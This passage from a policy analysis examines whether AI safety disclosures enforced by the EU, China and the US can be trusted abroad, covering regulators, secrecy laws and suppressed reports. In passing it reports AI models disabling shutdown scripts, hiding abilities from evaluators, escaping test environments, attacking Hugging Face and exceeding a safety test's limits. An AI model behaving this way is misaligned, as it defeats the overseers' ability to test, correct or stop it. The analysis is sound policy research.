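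Staffing is the other weakness. When enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new team at 38. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030. In an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and other groups also warned that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. The Office has the legal power to check those declarations, but if three developers released major models in the same month, it would probably have to choose which to examine closely.

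### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

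The Omnibus also moved power to the EU level. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

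This gives more of the work to the Commission, which the Act doesn't require to be independent. If the Commission decided to be lenient with OpenAI during a trade dispute, a regulator in Ireland or Spain would have less room to act on its own. But separate national enforcement has problems too. Christoph points out that it has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, partly because some authorities lack resources. A small country whose economy depends on a few technology companies may also be easier to pressure than the whole EU.

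### Pressure from Washington

The American government can make enforcement expensive for Europe, even though it can't dismiss a commissioner. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that impose what he regards as unfair fines and rules on American technology companies. That April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published a code in July, about two months late. The delay had other possible causes, including the difficulty of getting hundreds of participants to agree.

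Competition and platform law provide better evidence. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns about American tariffs, then fined the company €2.95 billion. In December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade representative responded by threatening restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the United States. The Commission nevertheless opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualized images made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

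American pressure has not stopped the Commission from punishing large American companies, though it has affected timing at least once and may have affected the size of fines. Nobody outside the Commission can count the cases it decided not to open. The Omnibus isn't clear evidence that the Commission gave in to American pressure, because European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay, and the official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

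### An enforcer with few developers of its own

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission has less reason to protect them than their own governments do. A company that gives the Commission a false answer also risks a penalty that neither the White House nor the Chinese Communist Party can cancel. If it gives its home regulator a different account, an investigator may later compare the two records.

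In the earlier example of a capable regulator whose government suppresses three quarters of all warnings, a clean report raised a foreign official's confidence from 70% to only 73%. Suppose Brussels publicly exposed 30% of the hazards that stayed hidden at home, without adding false alarms. An unsafe developer would then look clean 56% of the time instead of 80%, and a clean record in both places would raise confidence to about 80%. But confidence would stay at 73% if Brussels had no sources of its own and relied entirely on documents that the home government had already censored.

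For American developers, those sources are limited. Their employees, logs and computers are mostly in the United States, and a company can keep a model out of Europe or use it only internally. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Many Chinese developers, by contrast, publish open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, so the AI Office can test it without permission. But a developer with few assets or customers in Europe might not pay a fine, and the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

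Europe has commercial reasons to be both lenient and harsh with American developers. Its businesses use American models and would suffer from a recall, but the Commission also wants European developers to catch up. An American official might suspect protectionism if the Commission condemned OpenAI, but for the same reason should be more impressed if it examined OpenAI closely and found nothing wrong. The EU is Mistral's home government, so a clean report on Mistral deserves the same suspicion as an American regulator's praise for an American company.

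A home government could also forbid a developer to answer European regulators. China restricts what its companies may hand to foreign authorities. The United States can classify information or control exports. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for some allies, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. A similar rule could force an American developer to risk either a European fine or prosecution in the United States.

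Such a ban would at least be visible to the Commission. A request under Article 91 specifies the information it seeks, so the AI Office could learn from a refusal where to look next, and it could demand restrictions on the model if it suspected a serious risk. A secret order to conceal an incident would be much more effective, because the Office can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about.

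Governments outside the EU see much less than the Commission does, because the Act protects developers' confidential information. But Article 78 allows the Commission to share it with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. With such an agreement, Australian officials could read what OpenAI told the Commission about an incident and compare it with what the company told them.

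## Enforcement in China

A Chinese developer gives its most detailed safety documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which doesn't publish them. Foreign governments usually learn only that a model has passed. To judge what a pass means, they need to know which tests the CAC requires and who controls the CAC.

### One office with two names

The CAC is a state agency that writes regulations and fines companies. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Zhuang Rongwen, who became the CAC's director in 2018, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

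The Party can replace the CAC's director at any time. Lu Wei, the first director, lost the post in 2016 and was sentenced to 14 years in prison for bribery in 2019. The Party's discipline inspectors had also accused Lu of deceiving the leadership. Lu may well have been guilty, but any CAC official who considers embarrassing the leadership knows that the leadership controls promotions, investigations and trials.

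The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also oversees AI companies. It licenses telecommunications firms and receives reports of software vulnerabilities. Its duties include promoting the AI industry, so it has a stake in the success of the companies it supervises. Its minister answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, whose leaders are senior Party members.

Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. The CAC uses the committee to maintain its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the main safety standard for generative AI, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.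 These developers know how the models work, but they also helped shape the tests they would have to pass.

### What a developer files

In 2023 the CAC and six other agencies, including the industry ministry, issued rules for generative AI services. If a service is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, its developer must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the CAC. The rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A model in training therefore needs no filing, even if it can already break out of its test environment.

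The developer sends the CAC's provincial office its own safety assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office reviews these documents and forwards them to Beijing. Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were testing models from companies including Alibaba and Moonshot, and that many of the questions concerned politics and Xi.

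The standard GB/T 45654–2025, in force since November 2025, describes what the assessment should cover. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The standard is formally voluntary, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a developer that ignores it risks a delayed launch.

Developers have to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

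A separate test checks what the model refuses to answer, using at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

Very little of this material is public. Developers must tell users the service's purpose and limitations and summarize which models and algorithms it uses. The CAC publishes a list of services that have completed filing (302 by the end of 2024), but not their assessments or test results. A foreign official can confirm that a chatbot is on the list but can't see whether 91% or 99% of its answers passed.

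Thorough checks on every model would take a lot of work, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its note on the translation, CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced when competition is fierce and developers update their models so quickly.

### Political content and severe hazards

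Most of the standard's 31 risks concern the content of a model's output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

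None of the 31 explicitly covers help with biological weapons, autonomous hacking or a model that escapes human control. An official could stretch "endangering national security" to include some of these, but the standard doesn't require developers to test for them. Its 90% pass mark also suits offensive remarks much better than catastrophic risks, because a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in one answer out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

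A completed filing is therefore weak evidence about severe hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of safe models and 90% of models with dangerous hacking abilities complete the process. A foreign official who was 70% confident that a model was safe would become only about 71% confident after seeing it on the CAC's list. The result would be similar for any hazard that the assessment doesn't test for. The filing system does show that the CAC can make hundreds of companies test their models before release, and the agency could add severe hazards to the same process.

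TC260 already takes such hazards seriously in another document, version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released the framework on 14 September 2026, having prepared it under the CAC's guidance with help from a CAC technical center, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could outpace human control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke out of test environments into real outside systems, and it notes that such behavior makes safety tests less reliable.

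The framework isn't legally binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Chinese developers may follow the framework's advice because they expect the CAC to ask whether they have, but a foreign government has no document in which they must disclose this.

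Other parts of the Party also discuss severe risks openly. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). But the Party's concerns go beyond accidents. In September the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). A report about a model that could help overthrow a government might alarm Beijing even more than Washington, and Beijing would have more reason to keep the report secret.

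A general AI law could turn some of the framework's advice into duties. The State Council promised a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. Its 2026 agenda again calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. In October 2026 experts were still producing drafts of their own, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organization Concordia AI. For now, China regulates AI through narrower rules and an AI clause added to its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

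### Four hours to report an incident

China has strict deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, though the rules aren't specific to AI. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report "relatively major" incidents within four hours of discovering them. These include leaks of at least a million people's personal information and direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Companies must also file a full report within 72 hours and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

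A company that reports late, leaves something out or lies can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, and the individuals responsible up to 1 million yuan. The maximum for a company is not much more than California's SB 53 allows for one violation. But SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so the CAC could learn of a serious accident much earlier than California would. Prompt reporting can reduce or cancel the penalty for the incident itself.

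The rules appear to cover only incidents inside China, so they may not apply to offshore breaches, which foreign governments most need to know about. If a Moonshot agent broke into an American company and caused all the damage there, Moonshot might not have to report it. Any report would go to the CAC, not to American officials.

### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares public disclosure by American and Chinese developers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies from A to F. The grades below come from its summer edition.

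| Developer | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
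| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

All five American companies had published safety frameworks, while none of the three Chinese companies had. On the index's scale, where an A is 4.0, the American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't.

The law explains part of the difference. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Future of Life Institute notes that American companies published fuller ones as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Chinese developers have no such duty at home. But the law doesn't explain all of the difference, because xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last despite being based in the EU.

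The index relies on public material and the companies' own answers. It gives Chinese developers no credit for test results that only the CAC has seen, and a polished American framework can still be false. The grades therefore show how much information foreign readers have, which is very little for Chinese companies. They don't show that Chinese models are less safe. The gap may have narrowed since June. In September, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

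### The law on what companies may tell foreigners

A Chinese developer that wants to disclose more abroad has to consider the state-secrets law, which China tightened in 2024. The law covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defense. If a company disagrees with an official about whether something is secret, the secrecy authorities decide, not a judge. Giving state secrets to a foreigner can carry a life sentence. The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are unclassified official information that could do harm if leaked. A CAC letter ordering a company to fix a dangerous model might well qualify.

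The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose their business license. The ban probably also covers requests from the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't stop a developer such as Moonshot from publishing a safety report on its own website. The law therefore can't by itself explain why Chinese developers publish so little.

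New controls on exporting AI followed in October 2026. AI Safety in China concluded that they would not end the release of open weights, so foreigners should still be able to test many Chinese models for themselves.

### The overseas-listing case

In 2023, Chinese officials tried to change what companies told foreign investors. A company that sells shares abroad must publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business. As with an AI safety report, one country's law requires the prospectus and foreigners rely on it.

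Under Chinese rules that took effect on 31 March 2023, companies had to file their overseas listings with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which supervises the stock market. The rules also banned comments in listing documents that misrepresent or disparage China's laws, policies, business environment or courts. *Law firms told to tone down China risk disclosures for IPOs*, published in The Standard, also describes this ban. Even an accurate statement in a prospectus can disparage a court. A bilingual copy of the rules filed with HKEX, the operator of Hong Kong's stock exchange, shows that the regulator must follow the decisions of both the Party and the state.

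On 20 July the CSRC met lawyers from more than ten Chinese firms and told them to tone down descriptions of China-related risks, according to Yeung's *In the News* (2023). In a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, *Beijing pushes for toning down of China risks in IPO prospectuses* (2023), three unnamed people said the lawyers were also warned that if they didn't comply, their clients could lose approval for their listings. By mid-August law firms were scrambling to follow the guidance, according to five people cited in Reuters' *Heeding Beijing's call, law firms tone down China risks in IPO applications* (2023).

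The text of the rules is public, but the account of the meeting relies on anonymous sources. The account is still good evidence because several people described the meeting independently and the instruction fits the rules. The CSRC told a small group of lawyers what it wanted and relied on their concern about approvals, so it did not need to censor each prospectus. The CAC could influence AI safety reports in the same way, because developers need it to accept their filings.

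Three days before the meeting, by contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had published a sample letter asking Chinese companies for more specific disclosure. The SEC could refuse to let a company sell shares in New York if its prospectus was too vague, so Beijing couldn't remove every warning without Chinese companies losing access to American investors. A foreign government that reads a Chinese AI report usually can't make a similar threat unless the developer needs its market.

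The CSRC did not propose its first fine for a breach of the listing rules until April 2026, according to China Daily's *China to issue first fine for overseas listing rule breach* (2026). The proposed fines for the company, its executives and its advisers totaled 5.2 million yuan, or about $760,000. The lawyers had begun to comply nearly three years earlier, so a foreign reader who counted only fines would have missed most of the rules' effect.

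### Courts and campaigns

Chinese citizens and companies can sue government agencies, and they sometimes win, mostly against local officials. But Party committees oversee the courts and influence judges' careers. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

A developer would face additional obstacles if it sued the CAC. The law that allows lawsuits against state agencies doesn't extend to Party bodies, and the CAC is both a state agency and a Party body. Under the Data Security Law, decisions in national security reviews of data processing are final, so the developer couldn't appeal them. It could challenge an ordinary fine, but it would then need the CAC's cooperation for its next model.

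The case of the ride-hailing company Didi shows how little a large company can do against the CAC. In July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, the CAC announced a security review. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, and that July the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. Didi said it sincerely accepted the decision and didn't go to court, so no judge reviewed the CAC's case, which may have been strong.

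Chinese regulators often enforce the law in short, severe campaigns separated by long quiet periods. In her 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how officials tolerate violations while the leadership wants growth, then compete to look strict once its priorities change. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which had never completed the required filing.

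So many violations in so short a time suggest that enforcement had been patchy before. They also make the chance of punishment hard to estimate. A developer that hides a hazard may run almost no risk when there is no campaign, but the same lie during one could put it out of business. A foreign official should consider when a Chinese disclosure appeared as well as what the law required.

### Where Party control helps

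The CAC had Didi's app taken down within days, which an independent regulator would have struggled to do. Intel, by contrast, fought its European fine for 15 years and won. If Xi decided that hidden AI accidents threatened China, the Party could order every developer to hand over its logs that week, and few would dare to refuse. The Party has already used such power to get cities to report air quality more honestly.

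Nuclear power in China is the best example of a dangerous technology that a party-state regulates seriously. The National Nuclear Safety Administration belongs to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, so it has no more independence from the Party than other agencies. China has nevertheless built dozens of reactors without a publicly known major accident. An accident would hurt Chinese people first and could stop the program, so the leadership has a strong reason to want strict inspectors.

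Foreigners also have some ways to check. At China's invitation, teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the Chinese regulator in 2010 and 2016. China also submits safety reports to other countries under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The agency's inspectors can visit the civilian facilities that China has opened to them, but these visits are meant to account for nuclear material. None of these checks provides permanent outside supervision of reactor safety.

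A 2021 incident at the Taishan nuclear plant shows why outsiders matter. Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant, warned the US government of a possible radiological threat. After CNN reported the warning, the Chinese regulator said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that no radiation had leaked. The operator shut the reactor down several weeks later. The regulator's explanation may have been entirely accurate, but it came after a foreign partner had alerted another government, and most Chinese AI developers have no foreign partner with the inside access to do the same.

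Chinese scholars also have reasons to doubt American policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China won't accept compliance rules that the US defines alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

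Recent history supports the stronger claim that American policy is less reliable than Chinese policy. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, while China's filing system has operated since 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

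This criticism of federal policy is fair, but a reliable rule does not guarantee reliable reports. China's filing duty will probably last for years, but foreign readers will still see almost nothing that developers file. Beijing can also reverse its policies abruptly, as Didi's investors learned. If an American president cancels a federal disclosure rule, states can still pass their own.

### Legal power and documented interference

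No public evidence shows that Chinese officials have suppressed a developer's report of a severe AI hazard, but they have the legal power to do so and have interfered with information in related fields. The instructions to listing lawyers are the closest documented case involving disclosures to foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the US, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This could also keep safety information from foreigners.

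Some evidence suggests that China does not suppress all unfavorable findings about its AI models. A large state-affiliated think tank published tests showing that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to AI Safety in China. In 2025 DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature*, including results on how attackers could get around its safeguards. Foreigners also know that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acted outside the limits of a safety test. But these disclosures mostly embarrass the developers, not senior officials.

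The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A successful order to stay silent leaves no public trace, and the people who could reveal it have little protection. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai and urged Alibaba and DeepSeek to set one up too. An engineer who went to a foreign journalist would risk prosecution under the secrets law. Still, many people work on Chinese models and some later move abroad, so a large number of suppressed accidents would probably have led to at least a few leaks.

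A foreign official can allow for this by using different estimates for different kinds of accidents. Suppose Chinese developers discover 60% of hazards and report them to the CAC, Beijing agrees to pass the reports on to Washington, and safe developers raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Suppose also that an American official starts out 70% confident that a developer is safe. If Beijing withholds 10% of reports about accidents that would embarrass only a company, a clean record would raise the official's confidence to about 83%. If it withholds 90% of reports about accidents that involve the army or the leadership, a clean record would barely change the official's confidence.

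In China, nobody outside the Party can make the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) open its files. California also keeps incident reports confidential, but its attorney general can use them in a lawsuit, its legislators can hold hearings, and a new governor can disclose information that the previous one hid.

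## When the enforcing state is itself being assessed

A disclosure law lets the state check on the developer. A foreign government that also distrusts the state has to consider what that state would lose if the truth became known.

### What the state has to lose

The enforcing state would often lose nothing from an honest disclosure. If a small company's tutoring app tells children how to make chlorine gas, regulators in California, the EU and China all want to know, and none of them has much reason to hide it from the others. A party-state can enforce strictly in such a case, as China's central government did when it stopped cities from underreporting their smog. A report that finds no problems is then about as reliable as the regulator's inspectors.

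A disclosure mandate reassures foreigners much less when the state enforcing it shares the developer's interest in keeping problems quiet. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions properly only during official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. German authorities had approved Volkswagen diesels with similar software for sale in Europe. They may have known nothing about the fraud, but Volkswagen was one of the country's largest employers, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of its voting shares. After the Americans exposed the cheating, German officials ordered a recall and prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion. The American and Chinese governments both want their own AI developers to lead the world, so either might prefer to handle an embarrassing accident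 quietly.

A mandate hardly helps when the state is hiding its own conduct. For example, an army laboratory might be training a model to shut down foreign power grids, or an intelligence service might have told a company to copy a rival's model. The government that should detect and punish a false report is then behind it, so lying carries almost no risk.

The earlier arithmetic shows how quickly the evidence weakens. In this illustrative example, a foreign official again starts out 70% confident that there is nothing to hide, and we ignore false alarms for simplicity. If there is a real problem, the enforcer receives a report of it with probability *d*, and the state suppresses that report with probability *s*.

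| What the state stands to lose | *d* | *s* | Record looks clean despite a real problem | Confidence after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.05 | 24% | 91% |
| The developer's success | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Its own secret | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99% | 70% |

The value of *d* is low in the last row because disclosure laws rarely require anyone to report on the state's own programs. Better inspectors wouldn't change much. If *d* rose to 0.8 and the state still suppressed nine reports in ten, a clean record would raise the official's confidence only to about 72%.

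A reader abroad often can't tell which row applies. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own experiments, and California sued. If a similar model had escaped while OpenAI was adapting it for the Pentagon, California could still have investigated, but federal officials would have had strong reasons to classify the evidence.

### What the laws leave out

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but its definition of such a risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore doesn't have to assess the danger of the Pentagon lawfully using its model to plan cyberattacks.

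The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the civilian use remains covered. A French official could read a filing on the hospital version and learn nothing about the changes the army had asked for.

China's rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they exclude the military without mentioning it. The Data Security Law more explicitly leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which will "separately formulate" the measures. The Cybersecurity Law treats military networks in much the same way.

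These exemptions are easy to defend. No government would publish the weaknesses of its own weapons, and a legislature that tried to force it to would probably get false reports. When an exemption is written into a public law, foreigners can also see where to stop relying on the disclosures. But these laws leave out the systems that American and Chinese officials fear most in each other's hands.

### The rulebook Washington won't publish

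The federal government's voluntary review of new models shows how national security can take over a civilian safety process. The White House created the review in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes the benchmark's secrecy.

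In August, officials described the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the tests for whether the framework covers a model. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

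Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything except a few names.

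On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

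The lawsuit has still produced a little information. The government had to list each record it withheld and cite a legal reason, so anyone in Beijing can learn the framework's title, length and date. A judge can also read the documents in private and order their release. That may take a long time, and may never happen if the judge accepts that officials properly classified the documents. Other requesters face long delays too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year.

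Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British or Australian testers could lose access to a model because of a rule they aren't allowed to read.

The review could even make a rival more afraid. An American official may see it as a sensible way to find dangerous hacking abilities before criminals do, while a Chinese official may see an intelligence agency getting early access to the world's best hacking tools. Both could be right, and a clean result from the review wouldn't help the Chinese official decide between the two views.

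### Twitter's redacted report

American officials have also stopped a company from publishing accurate information about its dealings with the government. In 2014 Twitter drafted a report on how many national security demands for user data it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI decided that the totals were classified and let Twitter publish only a redacted version, so the company sued.

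The government let companies report in broad bands how many national security letters, a type of FBI demand for customer records, they had received. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) explains that a company with 20 letters would report "0–499", and so would a company with 498. Readers could not tell these companies apart, and because the band started at zero, a company that had received no letters could not show it.

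After nine years of litigation, a federal appeals court ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). The judges had read classified statements from officials and concluded that Twitter's figures "would risk making our foreign adversaries aware of what is being surveilled" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

The court treated the prospect of foreign governments reading the report as a reason to suppress it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that American courts will protect disclosures to foreigners. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to official secrecy. The judges may still have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't assess it without the classified statements.

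Twitter could at least challenge the order, and it did so publicly. A foreign reader of American transparency reports therefore knows which numbers the government has hidden and roughly how. An AI developer under a similar order could presumably sue too, unless the order also barred it from revealing that the order existed. But it could not count on a judge to overrule intelligence officials about what a foreign adversary might learn.

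### The red-teaming study that stayed in a drawer

In October 2024, several dozen researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped organize it. WIRED reported in 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that some parts of NIST's guidance on AI risks had been hard to apply.

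NIST never published the completed report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. The evidence is therefore insiders' testimony rather than a document.

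If their account is right, officials suppressed the work because they guessed their future superiors would dislike it, and nobody in the new administration had to order it. A law that bans political orders to a regulator wouldn't have prevented this. The problem wasn't confined to one party. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. A few months later, the Trump administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

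The government seems to have had little to lose from publishing the results, since red-teaming a few commercial systems shouldn't have threatened any state secret, but it still withheld them. A foreign official should therefore not assume that *s* is zero for an American report merely because its subject is harmless. However, the results stayed secret for less than a year, because dozens of outsiders had taken part and some people who knew about the report were willing to speak to a reporter.

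### Software flaws and China's security services

The clearest examples from China concern software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system. Like an AI incident report, a vulnerability report contains information that the public needs to protect itself and that a spy agency may want to use in an attack.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Nobody may give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. During major national events, nobody may publish a vulnerability without approval from the Ministry of Public Security. An American company with customers in China could therefore have to tell the industry ministry about a flaw before finding a way to fix it.

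In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's reporting system also passed information to organizations that work with Chinese intelligence, including an office of the Ministry of State Security. It would be hard to prove that a particular disclosure led to a particular attack, but foreign software companies have good reason to see the mandate as a way to supply attackers with information as well as a safety measure.

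In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice and helped the foundation fix the flaw. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too. The penalty was mild, but it showed other companies that they should tell the ministry first. Alibaba did not challenge the penalty publicly, and suing a ministry that licenses much of its business would have been reckless.

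A second case concerns the Chinese National Vulnerability Database, which an office of the Ministry of State Security runs. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future compared its publication dates with those of the equivalent American database. The Chinese database was generally faster, but it took unusually long to publish some of the vulnerabilities that were easiest to exploit. Recorded Future suspected the ministry was first considering whether its own hackers could use them.

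When Recorded Future checked again in 2018, somebody had changed the publication dates of at least 267 of the suspicious entries, which hid the delays. The company could show this because it had kept the original dates. It sells intelligence to governments and companies, so it had a commercial interest in a dramatic finding, but a bookkeeping error would be unlikely to affect almost exactly the entries it had criticized. Nobody inside China publicly corrected the record.

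The two countries are better compared by how such cases came to light, and whether anyone suffered for revealing them, than by the number of cases. A country in which people can expose interference will accumulate more documented cases, even if it interferes less. Foreigners know about the American interference because Twitter sued and insiders spoke to WIRED, and about the altered Chinese dates because an outsider happened to have copies.

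### Plutonium that inspectors can weigh

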